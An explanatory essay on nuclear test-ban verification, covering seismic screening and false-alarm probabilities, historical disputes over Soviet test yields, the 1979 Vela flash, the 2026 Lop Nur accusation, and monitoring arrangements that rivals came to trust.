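*CTBTO: Goals, Networks, Data Analysis and Data Availability* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) describes the centre's most effective test, which compares two measures of magnitude. One, mb, is based on waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and the other, Ms, on waves that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the explosion will have a smaller Ms. A tremor with a high Ms for its mb is therefore probably an earthquake, and the software screens it out.

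Depth is another clue, since many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill to place a bomb. The centre also considers whether the event was offshore, where an underwater explosion would produce clear signals at the ocean stations, and looks at the wave pattern at nearby stations.

An event that remains after screening is not necessarily suspicious. A small tremor's surface waves may be too weak to measure, so analysts cannot use the magnitude test to rule out an explosion. A large mine blast may also remain, because it is an explosion and seismic waves alone may not show whether it was nuclear.

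### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a member state, which has to judge compliance for itself, sets up a rule for treating some of the remaining events as possible nuclear tests. This formula gives the chance that such an alarm is real:

P(violation | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Here p is the base rate of violations among all events. The detection rate, d, is the share of violations that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless events that do. Analysts delete 53 per cent of the automatic system's events before anyone could mistake them for tests, so that figure is not f.

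In an invented case, a network records 10,000 events a year and one event a decade is a secret test, so the share of events that are tests (p) is 1 in 100,000. The alarm rule flags 95 per cent of tests (d = 0.95) and 1 in every 1,000 harmless events (f = 0.001). Over a decade, it raises about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.95 / 100.95, or just under 1 per cent.

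Better detection would hardly help, because even if the rule caught every test, only 1 per cent of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its level would raise that share to about 9 per cent. The rule could make only about one mistake in 105,000 harmless events, or roughly one a decade, for an alarm to be as likely real as false. The real workload is heavier than in this example. From 1999 to 2009, analysts approved about 64 events a day, or more than 23,000 a year.

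Radionuclide stations can provide evidence that a better seismic rule cannot. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive particles and gases, and Coyne and colleagues explain that some of them can come only from nuclear fission. Detecting these is therefore the network's main way of proving that an explosion was nuclear. Suppose that the stations pick up suitable traces after half of all underground tests, since the rock may trap the traces from the others, and that traces from another source match 1 per cent of the false seismic alarms. An inspection of the site might then find proof of 80 per cent of the real tests that reach this stage, and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000.

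| Evidence required | Real tests per decade | False alarms per decade | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic alarm | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Seismic alarm and radionuclides | 0.475 | 1 | 32% |
| Both, and an inspection | 0.38 | 0.001 | 99.7% |

The probability rises quickly, but a state that insists on every kind of evidence will miss more tests. In this example, a state that requires radionuclides would reject half of the real tests that set off a seismic alarm. Finding no radionuclides is weak evidence of innocence, because it only lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. A state with other reasons for suspicion might still want an inspection.

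The calculation also assumes that the sensors make mistakes for unrelated reasons. A second seismic program that used the same stations and the same estimates of wave speed might well repeat the first one's errors. Radionuclide stations are more independent, since an ordinary mining blast does not produce fission products. But civil nuclear plants release radioactive xenon, and the amount in the air varies widely. In 2025, the CTBTO was running three transportable detectors in Japan to study this background. If stray xenon matched 10 per cent of false seismic alarms instead of 1 per cent, the figure of 32 per cent would fall below 5 per cent.

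The wind makes accidental matches more likely. Radioactive material can take days or weeks to reach a station, and sampling and processing take at least two more days. Analysts have to work out where the air came from, and the wider the range of places and times they accept, the more likely they are to include a reactor's emissions. Coverage is also incomplete. The treaty calls for 40 stations to have radioactive gas detectors, and the CTBTO had approved 26 of these systems by the end of 2025.

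On-site inspection would give the clearest answer, but no state is likely to accept ten visits a year because of false alarms. In the invented case, radionuclide evidence reduces the number of sites to inspect to one or two a decade. Inspectors also need an accurate location, since the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. An error of 70 kilometres, GA's average for larger events in the 2009 comparison, could put the test site well outside that area, so analysts would first have to refine the location.

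The treaty's inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, they have practised in large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* announced a third, scheduled for six weeks in October and November 2026.

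## Disputes over false alarms

In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress that an estimated 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would arouse suspicion under a test ban because they would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton nuclear test. Of these, 100 to 500 would be in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

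The estimate mattered because the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the unexplained events. In February 1960 it proposed inspecting about 30 per cent of them, which it expected would require 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union.

Romney had very little data. When the experts met in Geneva in 1958, only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place. They expected their proposed network to leave unexplained 20 to 100 events a year of 5-kiloton size or more. That October the United States set off eight more underground explosions in Nevada, but only two gave useful seismic data, and the waves seemed weaker than expected. If a 5-kiloton test caused only a small tremor, more earthquakes would resemble it, because small earthquakes are more common than large ones.

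Soviet scientists objected that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. They also wanted to exclude stations about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out and weakens them. The Americans included these stations in their averages, which lowered the magnitudes.

Two of Romney's assumptions explain much of the error. Romney assumed that the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also seems to have converted yield to magnitude with the formula

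m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. This gives a 5-kiloton test a magnitude of 4.37. At what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later found that

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y,

which gives 4.97. Since earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, the difference of 0.6 made the number of similar earthquakes about four times too high. The overcount of earthquakes made it another 2.7 times too high, so the two errors together inflated the estimate about elevenfold. Seismologists later ruled out most of the remaining earthquakes by comparing their two magnitudes, mb and Ms.

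The Soviet Union had offered a clue to the second error. On 3 March 1960 its engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan, and told the Americans that the tremor was as strong as one from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, refused to accept this comparison without supporting details, but Richards and Zavales consider it about right.

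### The charge that Soviet tests were too large

The difference between the two countries' rock caused a much longer dispute after Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

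Stations around the world could easily detect and identify explosions this large, so the two governments disagreed only about their size. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how analysts estimated it. Each station measures the height of the first waves, and analysts calculate

m = log (A / T) + C,

where A is the largest ground movement in nanometres, T is the time in seconds that one wave takes to pass, and C corrects for the station's distance. They average the results from many stations, then convert the average to a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

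The formula for estimating an explosion's size from its seismic waves was based on tests in Nevada, and it overestimated Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan. The Earth's upper mantle is unusually hot beneath Nevada and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the Soviet sites absorbs less, so an explosion there produces stronger signals abroad than an equal explosion in Nevada. American scientists had already seen this effect in Alaska, where the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off in 1965.

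The US government kept its formula secret, but seismologists have published similar ones. A test of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.08.

A published formula for one type of rock in Nevada is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. An analyst who applied it to the Soviet test would get

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81,

and would conclude that the yield was about 467 kilotons, three times the legal limit.

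The Air Force began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons for Soviet tests soon after the treaty took effect in 1976. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow denied any violation. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference in rock. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a yield, so it recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested.

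At 150 kilotons, the published formulas differ by 0.4 of a magnitude unit. Subtracting only half of that would still make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like one of 265 kilotons, and any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons would appear to break the limit. The panel's choice reduced the risk of missing a violation but increased the number of false alarms. That can be reasonable for an intelligence service deciding what to examine more closely, but as a basis for accusing another government, it was bound to produce charges against tests within the limit.

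### What a "factor of 2" means

Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary by chance. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of 2. This meant that if analysts measured many 150-kiloton explosions, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half would fall between 118 and 190.

In 1987 Robert Barker, a senior Defense Department official, told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a true yield as high as 300. This made the upper end of the range sound likely. According to van der Vink and Paine, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600.

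Cheating by a smaller amount would be easier to hide. With the same spread of errors, a 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five of measuring 150 kilotons or less, but the results of many such tests would average close to 200. The Nixon and Ford administrations had used similar reasoning to conclude that the United States would notice sustained cheating and that an occasional large test would bring little military benefit. Barker disagreed about the benefit. Most Soviet long-range missile warheads by then had yields of about 500 kilotons or less, so a secret test of 300 to 450 kilotons could be useful.

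Averaging reduces only random errors. If analysts apply too small a correction, they will overestimate the yield of every Soviet test, and a hundred suspicious results will be no more convincing than one. When analysts used the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than chance would produce.

Both kinds of error were fixable. Other waves, including surface waves, provide separate estimates of the yield. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor K and their errors are unrelated, the combined factor is

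F = K^(1/√Z).

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. To fix the correction itself, the two sides needed to share the yields of past explosions so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's test sites. The treaty provided for this exchange once the parties ratified it. But some senators opposed ratification because they lacked confidence in the measurements, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved them. The exchange took place in June 1988.

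Van der Vink and Paine, who accuse opponents of a test ban of exploiting these uncertainties, wrote as critics of the US government. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Some of their evidence comes from US officials. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely, an argument that would apply to any state whose tests are hard to measure.

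### The American test that measured too high

President Ronald Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield.

The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But for a bomb of about 150 kilotons buried 700 metres down, misjudging the distance to the cable by one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic stations. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because the host has to prepare for the measurement. Frank Gaffney, who had recently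 left a senior post at the Defense Department and opposed a test ban, wrote that year that officials who wanted to delay a ban regarded such limitations as virtues.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX measure an American nuclear test. According to the Washington Post, the CORRTEX cables gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

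The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty, and it was probably right. If the measurement is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield as low as 125. Any country that tests close to a limit will sometimes get readings above it, however honest the country is. The US government accepted this for its own test while still accusing the Soviet Union of violations based on similar readings.

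The charge that Soviet tests had exceeded the treaty's limit faded as evidence accumulated. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded a type of seismic wave that travels through the Earth's crust from four of them, and the seismic estimates of their yields were all within 30 per cent of the published figures. In a February 1990 report, President George H. W. Bush's administration no longer called a violation "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new rules for verification.

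### A double flash in 1979

Everyone agreed that the explosions in Kazakhstan were nuclear tests. In other disputes, the signals were so weak or unusual that experts could not agree whether there had been an explosion.

Early on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light from somewhere around the South Atlantic and southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because its shock wave makes the surrounding air hot enough to turn opaque, which briefly hides the fireball until the air cools. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear explosions. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, which were both parties to the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, but both denied involvement.

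The satellite was ten years old, and the readings from its two light sensors did not match as well as they should have. American aircraft searched the region's air for radioactive debris and found none. A White House panel of scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of MIT, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. The mismatch suggested a light source close to the satellite, and the panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight.

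Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sounds recorded that morning and concluded that an explosion had occurred near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. In February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary that American scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright strengthened the case by linking the flash to small amounts of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

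A meteoroid striking the satellite could not have caused the underwater sounds or the iodine, so together they make a test more likely than the panel judged. But the iodine levels were very low, and the US government has never formally accused anyone. Critics have long suspected that the White House welcomed the panel's doubts, because accusing Israel would have been awkward only six months after Israel's peace treaty with Egypt. American officials had treated uncertainty as a reason to accuse in the dispute over Kazakhstan, but in this case it gave them a reason not to.

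### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity there. US officials said the tremor had features of an explosion and asked Russia to explain it. Newspapers reported that Russia might have carried out a secret test, which Russia denied.

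Seismologists outside government, who could examine much of the same data, placed the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University used recordings from a station in Finland to compare its waves with those from earlier nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya. An explosion tends to produce strong P waves and weaker shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. The tremor's shear waves were relatively strong, as an earthquake's usually are. About four hours later, a smaller tremor occurred at nearly the same place, which is common after earthquakes but hard to explain if a single bomb caused the first tremor.

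In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had found that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the Novaya Zemlya test site. The alarm had lasted less than three months. The activity at the site was real, and it probably made an ordinary tremor seem more suspicious. Recordings from several stations in different directions ended the dispute by making it possible to locate the tremor accurately.

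### The accusation about Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) contains the full speech. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by muffling them in underground cavities, a method called decoupling, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He made the accusation directly after explaining why President Donald Trump had ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries.

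Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes the new charge as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2019 the US had expressed only "concerns" about work at Lop Nur, China's old test site.

The test-ban organisation quickly responded that its network had not detected any event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). The Chinese ambassador, Li Song, said that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Li overstated the finding, because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and could not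 rule out a smaller or well-muffled one.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, another US official, added that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 GMT. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. The same day, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far too weak for it to judge their cause with confidence. This did not contradict its earlier statement. The published locations are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak events can be quite inaccurate.

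The seismic evidence weakly favours an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also detected the signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, the opposite of the pattern in the Kara Sea. But Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from a single station. An earthquake can look like an explosion from one direction, because the relative strength of its P and shear waves varies with direction. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

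Yeaw later said the event was a "probable explosion" and did not resemble typical mining blasts, according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, took the claim seriously partly because it might have some. Satellite images had also shown construction at Lop Nur over several years, including at least one new tunnel. On 17 February, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the accusation.

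If it was a nuclear test, its size is very uncertain. The formula for Kazakhstan converts magnitude 2.75 to about 5 tons, and the one for Nevada gives 36. Neither formula was made for Lop Nur or for such small explosions. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity to weaken its seismic signal, adds more uncertainty. Latter predicted in 1959 that it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, but Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies in which the largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt. For hard rock like the granite at Lop Nur, the study's estimate was 20 to 40. The yield could therefore be anywhere from 5 tons without a cavity to more than 1,400 tons with one. Dando similarly estimated tens of tons without a cavity and hundreds of tons, or even a kiloton, with one.

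Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026) searched the network's recordings again for signals resembling those of known past events, in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. The search covered a large area around Lop Nur over three days and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred within the same nine hours of the day and in places with a history of activity, which suggested mining and other industrial work. Analysts had not yet checked these automatic results.

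The network's official bulletin listed only one event in the area that day, about 80 minutes after the suspected test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, apparently refers to the same tremor, which it describes as magnitude 4.1 and about 200 kilometres from the test site. CSIS thought the tremor was unlikely to be connected with the site and found nothing conclusive in satellite images.

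Kitov's method can detect much smaller events than routine processing can, and at sites with records of past tests it may detect explosions as small as a few tons. But greater sensitivity doesn't remove the ambiguity. The method also detects many more earthquakes and blasts, and only one or two stations may record the smallest of them.

More seismic stations or an inspection would help settle the dispute. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own test site. Inspections cannot begin until the 1996 treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including the United States and China. Each government therefore had grounds to blame the other for the lack of evidence. As the months passed, an inspection would have become less likely to find short-lived radioactive gases.

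The two sides had not resolved the dispute by the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to study how to detect decoupled tests. They also released tracers, and planned to use the data to check their models and improve their detection software. Before applying the results to Lop Nur, analysts would have to correct for the difference between its rock and Nevada's.

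## How rivals came to accept instrument readings

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs tried to agree in advance on what instruments could show. President Dwight D. Eisenhower had refused to start political talks on a test ban until scientists settled how to monitor one. The quarrels over Soviet yields and Lop Nur, by contrast, began after a reading had embarrassed one side.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the American scientists to need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a diplomat who later bargained over the black boxes.

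### A network designed in six weeks

Evidence could change minds when there was plenty of data. Soviet scientists had calculated from theory that listening posts could pick up the pressure wave from an explosion at very long range. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical range was much shorter. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article by Scoville from the CIA's files, recounts that the Soviet side accepted this with minor changes.

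Neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked. The chief Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, once tried to win an argument by announcing that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that season, when Washington had admitted to 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed, so the Soviet figure could not have come from the methods under discussion. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) suggest that Soviet ships may have been listening to American radio traffic.

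Underground tests caused the most trouble. The smaller the explosion a network had to identify, the more stations each country would have to accept on its soil. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 stations, which the Western scientists estimated would identify 90 per cent of 20-kiloton explosions but only 5 per cent of 1-kiloton ones. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations. Fedorov made clear that this was unacceptable. William Penney of Britain then offered a compromise of about 170 stations on land and several ships. This network would recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those as weak as a 1-kiloton one.

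James Fisk, who led the Western team, asked Washington whether Penney's network was an acceptable risk but could not get an answer. Fisk suggested a report that described all three designs, but Fedorov would sign only a report that described one. On 11 August they settled on a network much like Penney's. The scientists had in effect decided how much risk of cheating to accept under a test ban, a political decision their governments had not made.

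### The same records, read along national lines

In January 1959 American diplomats announced that new tests in Nevada suggested the experts' conclusions were too optimistic. The Soviet Union refused to discuss the data until November, when American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva as Technical Working Group 2.

The Americans and Soviets could not even agree on the instrument. The Americans had used the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available. Soviet scientists objected that it did not meet the 1958 specification and distorted the signals. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met the specification, including the Soviet ones.

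They also drew different results from the same records. Because they disagreed about which stations to include, the Soviet scientists put the magnitude of one Nevada test at 5.1 and the Americans put it at 4.8. From five tests, the Americans derived the formula

M = 3.65 + log Y,

where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists excluded data from the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and preferred

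M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y.

For a 1-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because weaker earthquakes are much more common, this difference of 0.55 would by itself make the American count of similar earthquakes about 3.5 times the Soviet one. The two sides also disagreed about magnitude scales, and the Americans ended up with 25,000 such earthquakes a year and the Soviets with 3,000. In 1958 the experts had agreed on 10,000.

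Richards and Zavales cite formulas from later research that give a 1-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada, which is between the two estimates, and 4.45 in Kazakhstan, which is above both. The Soviet scientists' estimate was closer for tests on Soviet soil, but it was still too low and made those tests look harder to detect than they were.

Barth found no evidence in the verbatim records that the scientists were following orders. Washington had not told its scientists to stress disagreement, and nothing showed that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Among the Americans, Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, yet both defended the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. On the technical questions, however, every scientist's position matched his nationality. There were so few explosions to study that an honest scientist could defend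 either reading of the data, and each side was more suspicious of the reading that would hurt its own country.

### Inspection by rule or by vote

The number of earthquakes mattered because it could determine how many foreign inspectors entered the Soviet Union. In 1958 the Western scientists had proposed that any unexplained signal above a certain size should automatically lead to an inspection, but they lacked the time and data to work out the details. The final report said only that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" to an unidentified event that might be a nuclear explosion. The West could read this as requiring an inspection of every such event, while Moscow could read it as permitting inspections of some.

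When diplomats took over that autumn, the Western governments proposed that an administrator should send inspectors whenever an event met fixed criteria, and that a state that blocked them would be breaking the treaty. Under the Soviet plan, a commission would ask the suspected country for an explanation and then vote on whether to inspect, and any of the three nuclear powers could veto the decision.

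Under the Soviet plan, a country that had carried out a secret test would veto the inspection, so the plan would have deterred nobody. The Western plan asked the host to accept as many inspections as the instrument readings triggered, when nobody knew the instruments' error rate. Under an automatic rule, replacing the experts' estimate of unexplained events with Carl Romney's higher 1959 estimate would have multiplied the inspections about thirtyfold with no change to the treaty. Tsarapkin accused the Americans of producing the data to increase inspections. Jacobson and Stein think that Moscow might have demanded a veto anyway, but that the data gave it another reason to.

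The two sides also disagreed about who should run the stations. The West wanted about 60 people at each one, with no local citizens among the technical staff. This would have taken some 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. The Soviet Union wanted local staff, watched by one or two foreign controllers. The American ambassador, James Wadsworth, argued that only an international staff could guarantee honest readings, because the host could tamper with the instruments. Meanwhile, a panel of scientists in Washington was recommending unmanned stations, and the Soviet negotiator, Tsarapkin, used the contradiction against the West.

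Wadsworth suggested agreeing on easier articles before dealing with the veto, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. By the end of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on a preamble, 17 articles and two annexes, which covered matters as minor as the staff's diplomatic immunity.

The Soviet Union and the West also made progress on the veto. In January 1959 the Soviet Union had listed seven kinds of decision it wanted the power to block, including any accusation that a state had broken the treaty. It dropped accusations from the list after the West agreed that the control organisation would not accuse anyone. It also offered to give up its veto over inspections in return for a fixed number of inspections a year, which would have let the monitoring party choose to inspect the events that worried it most. But the two sides never agreed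 on the number, and the 1963 treaty created no control organisation.

### Four arrangements that worked

In four later cases, rivals came to rely on instruments. American sensor posts stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies in Sinai from 1976. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international committee of seismologists, tried out a worldwide network before the 1996 test-ban treaty. In 1986, American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site under a private agreement. From 1999, American monitors inside Russian factories measured weapons uranium as the factories diluted it into reactor fuel.

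| Case | Who owned the devices | Who saw the raw data | Who could call a violation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai posts | United States | American operators | Americans reported forbidden movements; Egypt and Israel decided what to do | Dozens of mostly minor incidents, and no attack through the passes |
| Scientific Experts' trials | Participating states | All participants | Nobody, as there was no treaty yet | Three trials, which shaped the 1996 treaty |
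| 1986 stations | American scientists | Scientists from both countries | Nobody officially | A larger joint network from 1988 |
| Uranium monitors | United States supplied them | Russian plant staff and visiting Americans | Either government, through a joint committee | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium diluted by 2013 |

In September 1975 Israel agreed to pull its troops back from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for an army crossing western Sinai. Each side feared the other would rush into the vacated passes. The United States sent up to 200 civilians, who ran three watch stations and four fields of unattended sensors at the ends of the passes. The sensors detected ground vibrations, sounds, body heat or pressure on a buried cable.

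A camel or a gust of wind could set off the American sensors in the Sinai passes, so operators used an alarm only to decide where to look. If an operator saw a military vehicle, the American mission reported it to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the area. Egypt and Israel each also had their own surveillance station nearby, so neither depended entirely on the Americans. The sensors shut down in early 1980, after Israel left the passes under its peace treaty with Egypt, and the mission carried out inspections until 1982.

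False alarms did little harm because someone with binoculars could usually check an alarm in a few minutes. The Western plan of 1958, by contrast, would have required sending foreigners into the Soviet Union to check one.

The Group of Scientific Experts began work in 1976 under the disarmament conference in Geneva. Its members came from both blocs to design and test a system for exchanging seismic data. Its instructions barred it from judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban. That rule protected the group from a problem the scientists of 1958 had faced, when whatever they wrote about a seismograph became an argument for or against the treaty.

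In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe three worldwide trials. In 1984 countries mainly exchanged figures taken from their own records, such as the arrival times of waves. In 1991 they exchanged recordings as well, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed them. In the last trial, from 1995 to 2000, a single centre near Washington did the processing before the work moved to Vienna. A scientist who doubted a result could go back to the recordings, and experts from rival countries learned to use the same methods before anyone had an accusation to make. The group that organized the trials had the same scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of Norway, for all 20 years of its existence.

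The stations of 1986 began outside government. In May the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that later arranged the measurements on the *Slava*, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended testing the previous August, so at first there were no Soviet tests to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during explosions. The stations could do little to catch a violation, but they showed that Moscow would allow foreign seismometers near its most sensitive site.

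That July, members of Congress proposed that a US government agency install 12 more stations. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House refused, even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. A consortium of American universities took up the idea instead, and in April 1988 it joined the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy in a monitoring programme. Van der Vink and Paine report that by 1993 the programme had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and seven under construction. A similar number of stations in the United States sent data to Russia.

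The uranium monitors served a 1993 commercial deal in which Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. At the plants, a pipe of gas containing weapons uranium, about 90 per cent uranium-235, joined a pipe of gas with about 1.5 per cent, and a third pipe carried the mixture away. American instruments on all three pipes measured the enrichment from the uranium's gamma rays. To measure the flow, they exposed the gas to neutrons, which split some of the uranium, and timed how long the fission products took to reach a detector downstream. Fission products from the weapons uranium also appeared in the third pipe, which confirmed that that uranium had gone into the mixture.

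The three sets of readings also had to agree with one another. If x is the share of weapons uranium in a mixture with 4.4 per cent uranium-235, then

90x + 1.5(1 − x) = 4.4,

so x is about 3.3 per cent, or 1 kilogram of weapons uranium for every 29.5 kilograms of the other kind. If a plant put in only half a kilogram, the mixture would come out at about 3 per cent, and the third pipe would show it. A host would therefore have to falsify several instruments consistently to hide a diversion. The monitors could not show that the uranium had come from a warhead, but the buyer could weigh and test what it received.

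### Sharing measurements and keeping judgment

In these cases, rivals accepted shared measurements, but people, not machines, decided what the measurements meant. The Sinai mission went furthest in giving that judgment to someone else. It relied on American observers whom both sides had invited, and they used the sensors only to decide where to look.

Under the 1996 treaty, states own and operate the stations on their territory. The organisation in Vienna analyses the data, but it does not declare that anyone has carried out a nuclear test. Ringdal and colleagues point out that this differs from the IAEA, whose own staff assess whether a state is complying. Governments therefore need their own experts. NORSAR, for example, gave Norway detailed assessments of the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the six North Korean tests, including information that the Vienna organisation has no mandate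 to supply.

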